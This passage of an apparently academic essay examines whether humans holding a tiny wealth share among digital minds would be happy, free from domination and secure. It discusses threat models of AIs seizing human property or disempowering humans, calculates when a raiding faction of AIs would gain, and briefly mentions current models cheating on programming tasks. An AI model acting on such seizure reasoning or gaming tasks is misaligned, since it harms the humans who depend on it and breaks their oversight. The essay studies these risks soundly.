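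Most people would compare themselves with both humans and digital minds. If someone gives digital minds a fraction *w* of the weight in her comparisons, the change in the 10,000-fold case becomes (1 − *k*(1 + *w*)) × ln 100. With a *k* of 0.8, she loses if *w* is above 0.25. With a *k* below 0.5, she gains even if she compares herself only with digital minds.

This calculation averages logarithms, so a few enormous incomes have a limited effect on it. If people instead compared themselves with the ordinary average, adding one digital mind with a million times today's income to a group of 99 humans with 100 times today's income would raise the reference income to about 10,000 times today's level. If they compared themselves with the median, the newcomer would make no difference. Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore (2010) found in British data that people's income rank predicted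 their satisfaction better than their distance from the average did. If people compare themselves by rank, one very rich newcomer moves each person down one place. Many such newcomers would put every human near the bottom, and further growth could not change that.

### Whom people compare themselves with

In a survey of workers across Europe that Andrew Clark and Claudia Senik analysed in 2010, three quarters said that comparing their income with others' was at least somewhat important to them, and they most often named colleagues as the people they compared themselves with. The Californian staff could look up any public employee in the state, but most of those who visited the site because of the email looked up people in their own department. Luttmer's respondents were most affected by neighbours they spent time with. People seem to compare themselves with others who are close to them and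 in a similar position. This suggests that a digital mind in a distant data centre would trouble them about as little as a sovereign wealth fund does now.

Colleagues are a less reassuring case, because workers might start comparing themselves with a digital mind within weeks if it attends their meetings and draws a salary. The risk is greatest during the transition, while humans and digital minds work side by side. Once machines do all the ordinary work, the remaining human workers would mostly have jobs because customers want a human, and their colleagues would be human too. Today's AI systems earn no wages, so researchers cannot yet observe how workers respond to a better-paid machine.

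People do not always resent those who are wealthier, even in the same workplace. In a study of about 2,000 employees at a large Asian bank, Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia told some of them what their peers and managers really earned. Employees worked fewer hours when they learned that their peers earned more than they had thought, but slightly more hours when they learned the same about their managers, probably because they hoped to become managers themselves. Humans could see digital minds' wealth in this way only if they could attain it too, for instance by partnering with digital minds or becoming digital themselves. However, Cullen and Perez-Truglia measured effort, and people can work harder without being happier.

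Reference groups also change as people's lives change. *Mobile but Miserable* (2026) finds that places with more economic mobility are happier up to a point, after which happiness declines. The pattern remains after allowing for income inequality, and it also appears for life satisfaction and optimism. One explanation is that people who move up meet richer people and start comparing themselves with them. The humans who do best under C could similarly start comparing themselves with digital minds, since they would be the most likely to do business with them.

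Disclosure rules can make people compare incomes less without changing what anyone earns. In 2014 Norway began to let taxpayers see who had searched for their records, and the number of searches dropped sharply. Perez-Truglia told the American Economic Association that this might stop people from snooping on their friends while leaving the records open to anyone with a legitimate reason. He said there are "a million ways in which you can disclose information" and that governments should look for those that do the least harm. A society of humans and digital minds could likewise publish the total holdings of each group and keep individual fortunes private.

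No comparable evidence shows that anyone can teach people to stop caring about rank, or can choose their reference group for them. The Norwegian rule made comparison more awkward, but Norwegians may have gone on comparing houses and cars as before. Under policy C, concealment would also make it harder for humans to tell whether their ten-thousandth share was still intact, because they couldn't see what digital minds own.

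## Philosophical arguments about inferiority and domination

Keeping digital fortunes private might spare people some envy, but it would leave them just as weak. Some philosophers think that being the weaker party gives a person grounds for complaint even if she is happy and richer than ever. If they are right, happiness surveys aren't enough to determine whether humans would do well under policy C.

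Suppose Marta lives under C. She has a hundred times today's average income and excellent doctors, and she doesn't care what digital minds own. Digital minds run the power stations, the courts and the police. They have always treated her well, but if they stopped treating her well, no human could do anything about it.

### Living as equals

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that justice aims to end oppression and let people live together as equals, an idea now known as relational equality. She was responding to philosophers who thought justice was mainly about compensating people for bad luck. In her view, society owes all its members whatever they need to function as equal citizens. Above that level, differences in income don't trouble her much, unless the rich can turn their money into status or political influence.

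Marta easily has enough money by this standard. Whether she is an equal citizen depends on other things, such as whether a court would hear her case against a digital mind. A vote might not help her much. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, if digital minds can vote too, democratic principles would give them, as an enormous majority, control over welfare payments and property law.

Samuel Scheffler writes in *The Practice of Equality* (2015) that when equals make decisions together, each lets the other's important interests limit the decision as much as her own do. If a couple is deciding whether to move for her job, his friendships should count as much as any comparable interest of hers. But digital minds could give Marta's interests the same weight as their own and still conclude that her income would do more good if they divided it among a thousand of themselves. Scheffler doesn't add up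 interests this way, but a utilitarian does, and so would choose policy B. The ten-thousandth that policy C sets aside for humans is a privilege, and equal consideration alone does not justify it.

Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) comes closest to Marta's situation. Kolodny argues that people have a claim against standing beneath someone else in a social hierarchy, separate from any claim to a better life. He takes hierarchy to consist of one-sided power or authority, or of unequal regard. Some hierarchy is tolerable. An employee takes orders from her boss, but she goes home at five, can resign, and has the same say as her boss in elections. Marta has no such relief, because the digital minds' power over her extends to most of her life and she has nowhere else to go.

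Kolodny is concerned with inferiority to other individuals, so if the machines were mindless tools, Marta could be inferior only to whoever controlled them. The complaint about inferiority is therefore strongest if digital minds are persons of some kind, but in that case they also have the strongest claim to a large share of resources.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to Marta's situation even if nobody looked down on her. He is the best-known modern defender of republican freedom, the view that a person is free only if nobody dominates her. In his 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to respect the weaker party's interests as the weaker party sees them.

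*Digital Domination* (2025) gives the traditional example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him but could at any moment. The slave will probably still adjust his behaviour to suit the master, so the master controls him without doing anything.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's account to superintelligent machines. He starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we're lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow answers that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind.

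Two parts of Pettit's definition clearly apply to Marta. Digital minds could cut off her electricity or cancel her title to her house, and these powers affect choices that would otherwise be hers, such as where to live. The remaining part, arbitrariness, depends on the institutions. A tax office interferes with everybody, but citizens can contest its decisions and vote out the government behind it. For Sparrow, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify what they do in terms citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop them if the justification fails. Digital minds could meet the first requirement by consulting Marta about everything, but to meet the second they would have to be weak enough for humans to stop.

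*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) contrasts superintelligent agents with central banks. Legislators let central bankers set interest rates, and this works partly because legislators can change the bank's mandate and occasionally do. A legal right to overrule a superintelligent agent means little if nobody is able to exercise it. Citizens can reform a badly designed institution, but reform doesn't close the gap in ability between them and such an agent.

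This argument fits a single superintelligence better than the many digital minds of policy C. A large enough crowd could overpower anyone today, and Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that republican freedom is impossible if coalitions that could form already dominate us. Pettit's side replies that an unorganised crowd doesn't dominate anyone because it is not yet an agent. If so, Marta is freer among millions of digital minds that disagree with one another than under one ruling system. But she still depends on some of them to protect her from the rest, and a million copies of one mind might organise within hours.

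Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold the human share and will design their successors to want the same. This would not satisfy Sparrow, who argues that humans would be unfree as long as an AI could harm them if it wanted to, even if it never wanted to. For humans to be free, the AI would have to be unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that a mind with such limits would be a genuine agent.

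Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents. That seems right, and it makes fixed goodwill more valuable than Sparrow allows. But fixed goodwill still doesn't give Marta any control. The humans who chose the digital minds' motives may have died before she was born, and she can't correct those motives if they rest on a mistaken view of what is good for her.

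Giving digital minds fixed goodwill toward humans may also be a way for humans to dominate them. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to engineer minds to consent to human privileges. They reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a "light touch" preference for respecting humans need not cause it inner conflict. Many people would still find it troubling if parents designed a child to be content serving them.

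Luck accepts that a friendly AI would dominate us but denies that this has to be bad. Sparrow's reasons apply equally to a perfectly good God, whom nobody could overthrow, yet many people would like such a God to exist. Luck also imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that can't act against human interests lets this happen, while one that can prevents it. The second future is better, although the AI dominates humanity.

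Pettit already accepts that interference is sometimes justified. The example shows more than that, because humanity as a whole wants the attack, so any check under human control would fail. But the example assumes that the AI judges correctly, and Luck is not confident that a real one would. Luck's other comparison is with parents, who need some uncontrolled power over their children to give them care and intimacy. That power normally shrinks as children grow up, whereas Marta's dependence would be permanent.

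### Levelling down

Derek Parfit's best-known reply to egalitarians is the levelling-down objection, from his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. Suppose a disaster destroys most of what digital minds own and leaves humans unaffected. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say the disaster improved the world in one respect, although it benefited nobody. Parfit noted that people can avoid this conclusion if they object only to unjust ways of producing inequality.

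The objection works well against complaints about wealth alone, but less well against complaints about domination. If Marta resents the digital minds' incomes, destroying their money only eases her resentment. But if the disaster also left digital minds unable to interfere with her at will, she would gain a freedom she didn't have before. People can often gain such freedom without destroying anything. For example, when a court stops a landlord from evicting his tenants on a whim, he loses power over them but still collects his rent.

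Courts may not be enough if the imbalance comes from a gap in ability. The other options would be to make digital minds less capable or not to create them. Humans would gain freedom, but either option could mean giving up a great many excellent lives, and somebody has to judge whether the freedom justifies that loss. Sparrow thinks we should reconsider whether to research AI at all, though he concedes that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become its pets.

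### Rich and secure but powerless

Many people reject these arguments because they think inequality is harmless once everyone is prosperous and secure. Zvi took this position in January 2026 in "Dos Capital", his answer to Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality after full automation. By Zvi's account, Patel had added that the inequality would be hard to justify even if ordinary people had $10 million a year while the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page owned galaxies. Zvi called this "perfectly okay" if the political order is stable and people can enjoy their $10 million in peace. He wrote that he would not mind who owned the galaxies if he and his loved ones stopped ageing and he had a thousand times his present wealth.

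In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, another reply to the same essay, Ben Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they meet every material desire.

Zvi acknowledges a good counterargument, that great wealth soon becomes power. He also grants that people with neither capital nor leverage would live on charity. One reader replied that he had the problem backwards, and that the danger is less that some people gain power than that others lose it. Another jokingly attributed his cheerful acceptance of other people owning galaxies to a "Man About To Be Killed By His Galactic Neighbors".

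Trammell and Patel worry about power as well as income. Two firms grow most of America's carrots, which does little harm, but concentrated ownership of capital would bring political and military power. They therefore want to redistribute capital itself. If only income mattered, they write, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds. They also note that people can have power because their work is needed or because they can destroy things. Automation removes the first kind of power, but Trammell and Patel hope that people could deliberately keep enough of the second to demand a say, much as office workers go to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit.

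The two sides therefore agree that power matters, and they disagree partly about whether wealth can be separated from it. Pettit's objection goes further, because it applies even to a reliably kind master. Marta would then be rich and her society stable, which would satisfy Zvi's conditions, but she still would not control the power others have over her. Anyone who thinks prosperity and security are enough has to say that she lacks nothing important. Whether her holding would be secure is a separate, empirical question.

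### Whether a complaint needs a loss of well-being

On a person-affecting view that counts only losses of well-being, Marta's subjection matters only if it makes her life go worse. It might do so because she lives in fear or, as Sparrow expects, spends her time trying to please the powerful. Freedom from domination might also be part of well-being itself, like knowledge and friendship, which appear on philosophers' lists of what makes a life good.

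The earlier formulas can include this cost. Suppose that subjection takes a fixed amount *d* from each person's well-being under C and nothing under A. (Humans might dominate one another under A, which would narrow the difference.) If wants level off, so that well-being is 1 − 1/*c*, then well-being under C becomes

1 − 1/*c* − *d*.

This never reaches 1 − *d*, however large the economy grows. If *d* is more than 0.1, Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that C is 90% as good as A cannot hold in any very large economy. The gain over today is much less sensitive to *d*, since a *d* of 0.1 raises the break-even growth factor only from 10,000 to about 11,000.

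If well-being is logarithmic in consumption, enough growth makes up for any fixed loss. If subjection is as bad as a tenfold fall in consumption, C matches today's level at a *G* of 100,000 but reaches 90% of A's gain only at 10^50. The 90% estimate is therefore hard to defend whether or not human wants level off early. It depends on wants levelling off early, but more wealth can't compensate people for subjection once they have nearly everything wealth can give them.

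A person-affecting view can also hold that an arrangement is objectionable only if some individual could make a complaint against it on her own behalf. T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, works in roughly this way, and Kolodny's claims against inferiority fit it well. Someone can have such a complaint without losing any well-being. If a man secretly copies his neighbour's house key and never uses it, he wrongs her even though her life goes on exactly as before.

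This reading also covers people who would never have existed without C. In Gregory Kavka's 1982 example, a couple conceive a child to sell it into slavery. The child has a life worth living and would not otherwise have been born, so the sale does not make it worse off, but most people think the couple wronged it. Similarly, if Marta's parents met only because of the new economy, she can object to the power that others hold over her even though she can't say that C made her life worse.

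On the complaint reading, C could make almost everyone better off and still leave almost every human with a serious complaint. A defender of C has to compare that complaint with the complaints people would have under the alternatives. Humans have a far stronger complaint against B, which leaves them nothing to live on. Under A, any digital minds that exist own nothing and depend on human goodwill, so they are in Marta's position but without her income. C may therefore be easier to justify than A or B.

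If nobody creates powerful digital minds, there are no such minds to complain and no human is subject to them. This supports Sparrow's conclusion, although a patient who dies of a disease that digital minds would have cured also has a complaint. Present-day humans could agree to C and waive their own complaints. Their agreement wouldn't settle Marta's complaint, since she was not there to agree, and few people think that anyone can validly sell herself into slavery, let alone someone else.

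### Pensioners, rhinos and royalty

Shulman and Bostrom compare humans with four protected minorities, namely white rhinos, the elderly, the disabled and the British Royal Family. The comparison is good evidence that people accept unequal spending. These groups differ a great deal in whether they are dominated and in what protects them.

The elderly as a group are not dominated. They vote, many of them own property, and they can use the same courts as everyone else. Younger voters also have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they have selfish reasons to keep pensions safe. Digital minds, by contrast, don't expect to become human. An old woman in a badly run care home may be dominated by its staff, even though society treats her age group generously.

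Disabled people can depend on others every day without being dominated, if they have enough control over the help they receive. Campaigners in Britain fought for cash payments that would let disabled people hire their own assistants, and Parliament authorised such payments in 1996. The care may be the same as before, but a disabled person who employs her assistant can dismiss him. Marta would likewise be freer if she could choose among competing digital suppliers of electricity and medicine than if a single benefactor provided both.

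White rhinos depend entirely on people's goodwill. By 2018 only two northern white rhinos were left, both females living under armed guard in Kenya. Pettit's theory is about beings who can contest what others do to them, so it may not apply to rhinos. Still, their situation is the closest on the list to that of Minsky's pets.

The Royal Family are wealthy and have the highest social rank in Britain, but Parliament controls their public funding. The grant for the king's official duties was £132 million in 2025–26, or about 0.01% of public spending, the same fraction that C gives humans. Parliament could abolish the grant and the monarchy, and no monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. The family keep their privileges mostly because of custom and popularity. If they lost those privileges, however, they would still be citizens with private property and access to the courts. Marta lacks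 that security because the same digital minds control both her privileges and her basic rights.

The human groups on the list are safe largely because they belong to a society of people with roughly equal abilities, many of whom would resist if the government mistreated them. Humans under C would lack that protection. Shulman and Bostrom use the comparison only to argue that a special human share is morally permissible. It supports that claim, but because of this difference it gives little reassurance about freedom.

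### A richer neighbour

Marta's complaint of inferiority may depend on living in the same society as the digital minds. Parfit imagined a world in which nobody had yet crossed the Atlantic, and people on one side were twice as well off as people on the other. If inequality is bad in itself, it is bad even in this world. Relational egalitarians would not object to it, because the two populations have no relationship. They would object strongly if ships arrived and one side started giving the other orders, even if nobody's wealth changed.

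People also compare themselves less with those who are far away. Thompson, who grew up in a small town in Wisconsin, recalls in Stratechery that his first flight, at about age ten, gave him some status because many of his friends had never flown. He expects people would not mind fortunes in distant galaxies, which would be "out of sight, out of mind".

Domination requires only that the stronger party be able to interfere with the weaker one. Luck describes an alien civilisation that could interfere with us at will but is so benevolent that it would do so only when that was right. On Sparrow's reasoning, it already dominates us, even if we have never heard of it. Luck finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed. This is a hard case for Pettit's view because people who don't know about a power can't fear it or try to please it. The case differs from C, where humans would know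 about the power over them.

Humans with a tiny share of the economy could still keep some distance from whoever holds the rest. Liechtenstein has about 40,000 people and no army, and Switzerland could easily conquer it. But that hardly makes Liechtensteiners the social inferiors of the Swiss, because they have their own parliament and courts, and other countries would object to an invasion.

Humans with their own institutions on Earth might live beside digital minds in much the same way. This would be difficult while both sides shared the planet's land and its limited capacity to shed heat. Shulman and Bostrom also expect that digital minds could work as administrators, advisers and personal assistants, which would give them closer ties to people than many human strangers have. If most digital minds lived elsewhere in the solar system and humans ran their own courts and police, Marta would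 deal with the digital minds as a foreign power. She would then have much less reason to feel beneath them, although they could still cut off her electricity.

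## Models of whether a small holding would be safe

Digital minds that run the power stations and the courts could take everything humans own, but they might never have a reason to. Several writers have tried to work out when a much stronger party would leave a weaker one's property alone. Most write about AIs in general, whether or not those AIs have interests that matter morally.

### Law, trade and precedent

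The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she cares much more about whether the locals obey laws that protect her savings than about whether they share her values. If robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, human savings should buy a comfortable but not central place in their world. A related essay on the same blog, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, argues that modest savings and secure property rights could keep someone's descendants alive even if richer neighbours outbid them for sea views.

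Hanson's conclusion depends on the robots applying one law to everybody, and they would need a reason to do that. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, suggest that trade could provide one. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They argue that without these rights, humans and AIs each do best by attacking first. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing, while if both attack, each gets 1,000. Contracts let the two sides trade instead, and each then earns 3 per round. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought.

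They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. This is true only of very patient traders. If each round counts for a fraction δ of the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that gives each round 0.1% less weight than the last would value endless trade at 3,000 and do better to attack. Discounting matters less when trade is frequent. With one round a day, an AI could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer to trade.

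Trust matters too, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If trade is worth 5,001, a side should trade only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that the other will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein also point out that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round. If both sides knew when human work would become worthless, each would plan to attack just before then. Each would expect this of the other and plan to attack earlier still, until neither had any reason to wait.

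Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay useful for a long time, even to AIs that do everything better. An AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, because doing the job itself would use chips it needs for something more valuable. An AI short of energy would have no such reason, since humans need energy to live. They accept that such an AI would do best to seize the world's power production and let humans starve. Energy is likely to be scarce in an economy that already uses as much sunlight as the Earth can bear, so trade would protect humans better during the transition than once policy C is well established.

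Guive Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* does not depend on humans working. Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, asks why the other American states do not rob Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other forty-nine could change the constitution and would win any war. He thinks they refrain mainly because robbing Alaska would make everyone fear for their own property and stop investing. AIs that robbed humans would similarly have to worry about being robbed next.

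In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the interviewer Daniel Filan objected that AIs could agree to rob only those who no longer produce anything, and productive AIs would then feel safe. Assadi replied that a productive AI will probably become obsolete one day and have to live on its savings, so it won't want a rule that lets others rob the unproductive.

Even a distant fear of this kind could be enough to deter an AI from joining the robbery. Suppose an AI expects to be obsolete in 100 years and gives each year 4% less weight than the year before. With steady consumption, the years after it becomes obsolete make up about 1.7% of the total weight. If joining the robbery would make it 0.01% richer, a 0.6 percentage point rise in its chance of losing everything at obsolescence would cancel the gain.

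Filan also suspected that AIs might avoid obsolescence, since engineers can inspect and upgrade software more easily than a brain. AIs that expected endless upgrades could rob humans without worrying that they would be robbed later themselves. Assadi asked why humans could not upgrade themselves too, for example by becoming digital copies. Perhaps they could, but that would help little for people who want to remain biological.

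Assadi's argument has three conditions:

- There are many AIs. A single dominant AI would have nobody to fear and no economy to preserve.
- They develop gradually, so that they become used to owning property and trading under human law. Assadi puts the chance of a sudden takeoff, in which AI software rapidly improves itself, at 5–10%.
- They coordinate imperfectly. AIs that could act as one would not need property rights, because the purpose of property rights is to solve coordination problems.

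The last condition is the hardest to count on under C, because digital minds are easy to copy and copies of one mind may coordinate easily. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce, partly for this reason. Assadi expects even very capable AIs to have trouble proving their intentions and binding their future selves. They might build a "treaty bot" together, an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

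### What a seizure would gain

If all digital minds acted together and took humans' 0.01% share of wealth, they would become richer by about one part in 10,000. Suppose the seizure also brought a 1% chance that frightened owners would stop investing and digital minds would lose 1% of their wealth. The expected loss would be 1% of 1%, or one part in 10,000, which cancels the gain.

The calculation is very different for a small faction, because it would keep everything it seized while others bore nearly all the economic damage. If it held one millionth of all wealth and took the human share for itself, its holdings would grow to 101 times their original size. A 1% loss from a general fall in confidence would be tiny by comparison.

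The table shows how the temptation depends on who takes part. It assumes that a coalition either gets the whole human share or loses everything it owns, and that it values wealth in proportion to the amount.

| Coalition's part of all wealth | Holdings after a successful seizure | Risk of losing everything that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% (all digital minds) | 1.0001 times | 0.01% |
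| 1% | 1.01 times | 1% |
| 0.01% | 2 times | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 101 times | 99% |

The last faction would be willing to gamble at terrible odds, and a more cautious one would also be tempted. A faction whose well-being rises with the logarithm of its wealth will never risk everything, but it will accept some gambles with a two-in-three chance of losing 90% of what it has.

The other digital minds have a reason to stop such a raid. If it would cost the digital side one ten-thousandth of its wealth in expectation, preventing it is worth up to that amount, which is a hundred times the faction's entire wealth. Small factions are therefore tempted to raid but weak, and the factions with more strength have little to gain. However, each mind would rather let the others pay for prevention.

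Coordination among digital minds could therefore harm humans or help them. If the minds can't organise, humans will be exposed to raiders. Minds that organise perfectly can take the humans' 0.01% and keep all of it, because none of them has to worry about being the next target. Humans are safest among minds that can run a police force together but don't trust one another enough to divide up what they would take from humans.

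The 1% chance of a loss of confidence is also only a guess. Dog owners don't fear for their pets when a farmer slaughters cattle, because everyone sees the two cases as different. If digital minds saw humans as a special case in the same way, the chance might be 0.01%. The expected gain from taking the human share would then be a hundred times the expected loss.

Humans might be able to deter a seizure themselves by making it destructive. Salib and Goldstein describe a war with even odds that destroys 20% of all resources, so each side can expect only 40% and both should prefer a settlement. Under C, the digital side would be almost certain to win, but it would gain nothing if the fighting destroyed more than 0.01% of all resources. While industry is confined to the Earth, saboteurs at a few power stations could plausibly do that much damage. Once industry has spread across the solar system,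 0.01% of it will be far more than people on Earth could destroy.

### Strength without a motive to share

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, argued in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, that people shouldn't take comfort in how few resources it would take to spare humans. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, was about $77. He could give a stranger that much without noticing, but he doesn't. Even a tiny share may not be given up if nobody has a motive to give it. Policy C would require a much larger share, 0.01%, which would have been $17 million of Arnault's fortune.

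Yudkowsky is right that a small holding isn't safe merely because the powerful would gain little by taking it. But Arnault doesn't steal $77 from strangers either, partly because he lives under laws that protect his own fortune. Hanson and Assadi rely on the same motive, so Yudkowsky's example doesn't refute their argument as long as the strongest minds still need such laws. His essay is a stronger objection to the argument from trade. Economic theory can show that two parties gain from trading, but not that the weaker one's work will earn enough to keep it alive. Horses, for example, were sent to the glue factory when their work no longer covered their upkeep.

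*On Owning Galaxies*, an essay about people who hope to exchange AI shares for galaxies, goes further and argues that human property law would not survive. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they hold only because somebody powerful enforces them. Many AIs might respect one another's property, much as countries respect treaties, but the AIs' agreements would not include humans.

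Whether humans would be left out may depend on how the agreements arise. AIs drawing up rules from scratch would have no obvious reason to include humans. But if the AIs had spent decades buying, selling and suing under human law, humans would already be included, and excluding them would require the AIs to agree on new rules. This is why Assadi cares so much about gradual development.

The essay also warns that a much cleverer AI could get people to sign away their property legally. A rule against selling the human share would prevent this, but would also limit what people could do with their wealth. The essay adds that even a well-meaning AI would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it arrived. This threatens today's shareholders more than the human share as a whole, which such an AI could divide more equally.

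Scott Alexander answered in the comments that the people who control the most advanced AIs will probably be rich and have a stake in the present order, and that there may be no time to replace it. Another reader replied that new technologies have often let new elites overthrow old ones. Alexander makes a fair case that money could still be worth something the year after superintelligence arrives, but his reasons are much weaker for later centuries, when the same people may no longer be in charge.

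Zvi adds that the argument about inheriting galaxies comes from an essay that also calls for heavy taxes on wealth. He suggests that if governments can tax fortunes to make the future fairer, property rights are already not permanent, and that such taxes are a mild form of what owners could face.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge doubts that owners can live indefinitely on wealth that others manage for them. Those who run an economy gain knowledge and bargaining power, while owners who contribute nothing lose the ability to check the managers' work. Millidge points to the aristocrats who lost their dominance to industrialists despite starting with most of the land. Under C, humans would depend on digital managers even to tell them what their share was worth.

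The economic model in Joshua Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) builds on the "jungle economy" of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which everyone knows who is stronger and anyone can take what a weaker party has without any loss to themselves. The strongest takes what it likes best, the next strongest chooses from the remainder, and so on, until the weakest get only what nobody else wants. If all the stronger parties have modest wants, the weakest might still do well. But Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries may gain from every additional unit of resources, in which case nothing is left for humans.

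Gans also shows that an AI in such a world may hold back from seizing everything, because it might first have to create another AI that specialises in gaining power, and that AI could turn on it. Humans face the same problem when they build AIs. But an AI that solved this problem, or was already strong enough to seize everything itself, would not be deterred. The model assumes that an AI loses nothing by taking things, so it describes a world where law has no force and can't be used to predict whether law would lose its force.

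### Rich but no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without anybody robbing them. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments look after citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, companies and governments lose much of their reason to respond to human wishes. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, humans remain wealthy, and may even become wealthier, while control over the economy moves elsewhere.

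Policy C comes close to this by design. If humans have 0.01% of all income and everyone pays the same tax rate, humans provide 0.01% of the government's revenue. If the economy grows 30% a year, the government could lose all of that revenue and growth would replace it in about three hours.

A government that wanted only to maximise output could then ruin humans without hostility. For example, a new rule on waste heat might raise digital output by 0.002% of the total and destroy a tenth of human wealth, which is 0.001% of the total. The rule would pass because the gain is twice the loss. After twenty such rules, humans would have 12% of their original share. Each rule might look like a reasonable trade-off, and no court would treat it as theft.

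Assadi's argument doesn't cover this kind of loss, because ordinary regulation would not make digital owners fear for their own property. One defence is to define the human share as a fixed percentage of the whole and top it up automatically after every loss. Somebody would still have to calculate and make the payments, and humans would have little economic leverage if the payments stopped.

### Digital voters

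Elections could give humans leverage that does not depend on their wealth, but only while they have enough votes. If one million digital minds could vote and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber eight billion humans after 13 months. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the digital minds could then rewrite property law.

Digital minds might not want to take the human share, because dividing it equally among them would raise each one's income by only 0.01%, or $6 a year for someone on $60,000. Promising this would probably win a candidate few votes, and humans would have strong reason to fight it because they would lose everything. However, if there were 10,000 digital voters for every human, human votes could decide an election only when the digital vote split almost exactly in half.

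Digital voters who sincerely believe in equality could be more dangerous to humans than greedy ones, because they could pass a law giving every mind an equal income. If there were 10,000 digital minds per human, that law would leave humans with 0.01% of the total, the same share that C offers. If there were a million per human, it would leave them with 0.0001%.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting the votes that can be gained by copying. They argue that if people could instantly duplicate themselves, a country would change its constitution to stop anyone from winning elections that way, perhaps by making each person share one vote with all her copies. A rule that would be fair for humans could also be fair for digital minds. Such a rule would slow the loss of human influence, but digital minds that were not copies of an existing voter might still deserve votes of their own.

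A constitution could also require human consent for any change to the human share. The American constitution similarly says that no state can lose its equal representation in the Senate without its consent. Such a clause would protect humans from ordinary majorities, but only to the extent that the majority respected the constitution.

Humans could also refuse to give digital minds the vote. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on this, but they note that foreign companies and resident non-citizens often can't vote and still have fairly secure property, because a country that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Digital minds without votes might be safe for the same reason, since they would do most of the work. Humans outvoted by digital minds would have less protection, because the rest of the economy would lose little by driving them away. But Assadi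 warns that if AIs lack rights, "humans against AIs" becomes the natural dividing line in any conflict.

### Supporters by design

Shulman and Bostrom propose a supermajority of digital minds who want to uphold the human share, which would address several of these threats. Such minds would have the motive that Yudkowsky finds missing. They would vote to keep the human share and object to a heat rule that ruined human property. They would also pay for police to stop a raiding faction, because they would care about humans directly and not only about precedent.

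It would work only if engineers knew how to give a mind a lasting motive. In defending the survival of property, Alexander argued that AI companies may learn to make future AIs follow a written specification as reliably as a good employee follows instructions. A reader objected that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests they have not really absorbed the intended values. Alexander answered that he did not claim today's methods were good enough, only that if humans survive, somebody will have found one that is. That assumption is reasonable when discussing policy C, which applies only if humans are still around to own something. But a method good enough to get humanity through the transition could still fail slowly over many generations of minds.

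Small errors in copying the motive would add up. Suppose each new generation of minds has a 99.9% chance of inheriting it intact, and once lost, it never returns. The chance that it survives 1,000 generations is then 37%. With a new generation every month, that takes 83 years. Minds that check one another's designs could correct many of these errors, since they would not all drift at the same time or in the same direction.

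Competition could also wear down the supermajority. If supporters start as 99% of all digital minds but grow in number one percentage point a year more slowly than the rest, they lose their majority after about 460 years. Their disadvantage depends on how many resources their loyalty takes up. If it takes only the human 0.01% out of growth of 30% a year, they grow 0.003 percentage points more slowly and would keep their majority for about 150,000 years, though no economy could grow that fast for so long. Loyalty is therefore much easier to preserve when it requires only small sacrifices. This supports Shulman and Bostrom's idea of a "light touch" preference, as long as policing rivals also continues to take few resources.

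The moral objection is that consent means little if the person who wants it has designed the mind that gives it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences in any case. That is true, but programmers need not choose preferences that benefit themselves, just as a couple who had to pick their child's temperament could pick curiosity over obedience.

A better defence of Shulman and Bostrom is that wanting to leave humans a ten-thousandth of everything would barely restrict a digital mind's life. Some minds might, on reflection, choose to leave humans that share even if nobody had designed them to.

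Even so, agreement that engineers built into digital minds can't show that the arrangement is fair to them. Justifying C to the minds who pay for it requires reasons that minds without the built-in preference could also accept. Digital minds may also remove the preference from themselves, or leave it out of their successors, if they later decide that their makers wronged them. Their support would be more secure if they could examine how they came to have it and still think the human share was justified.

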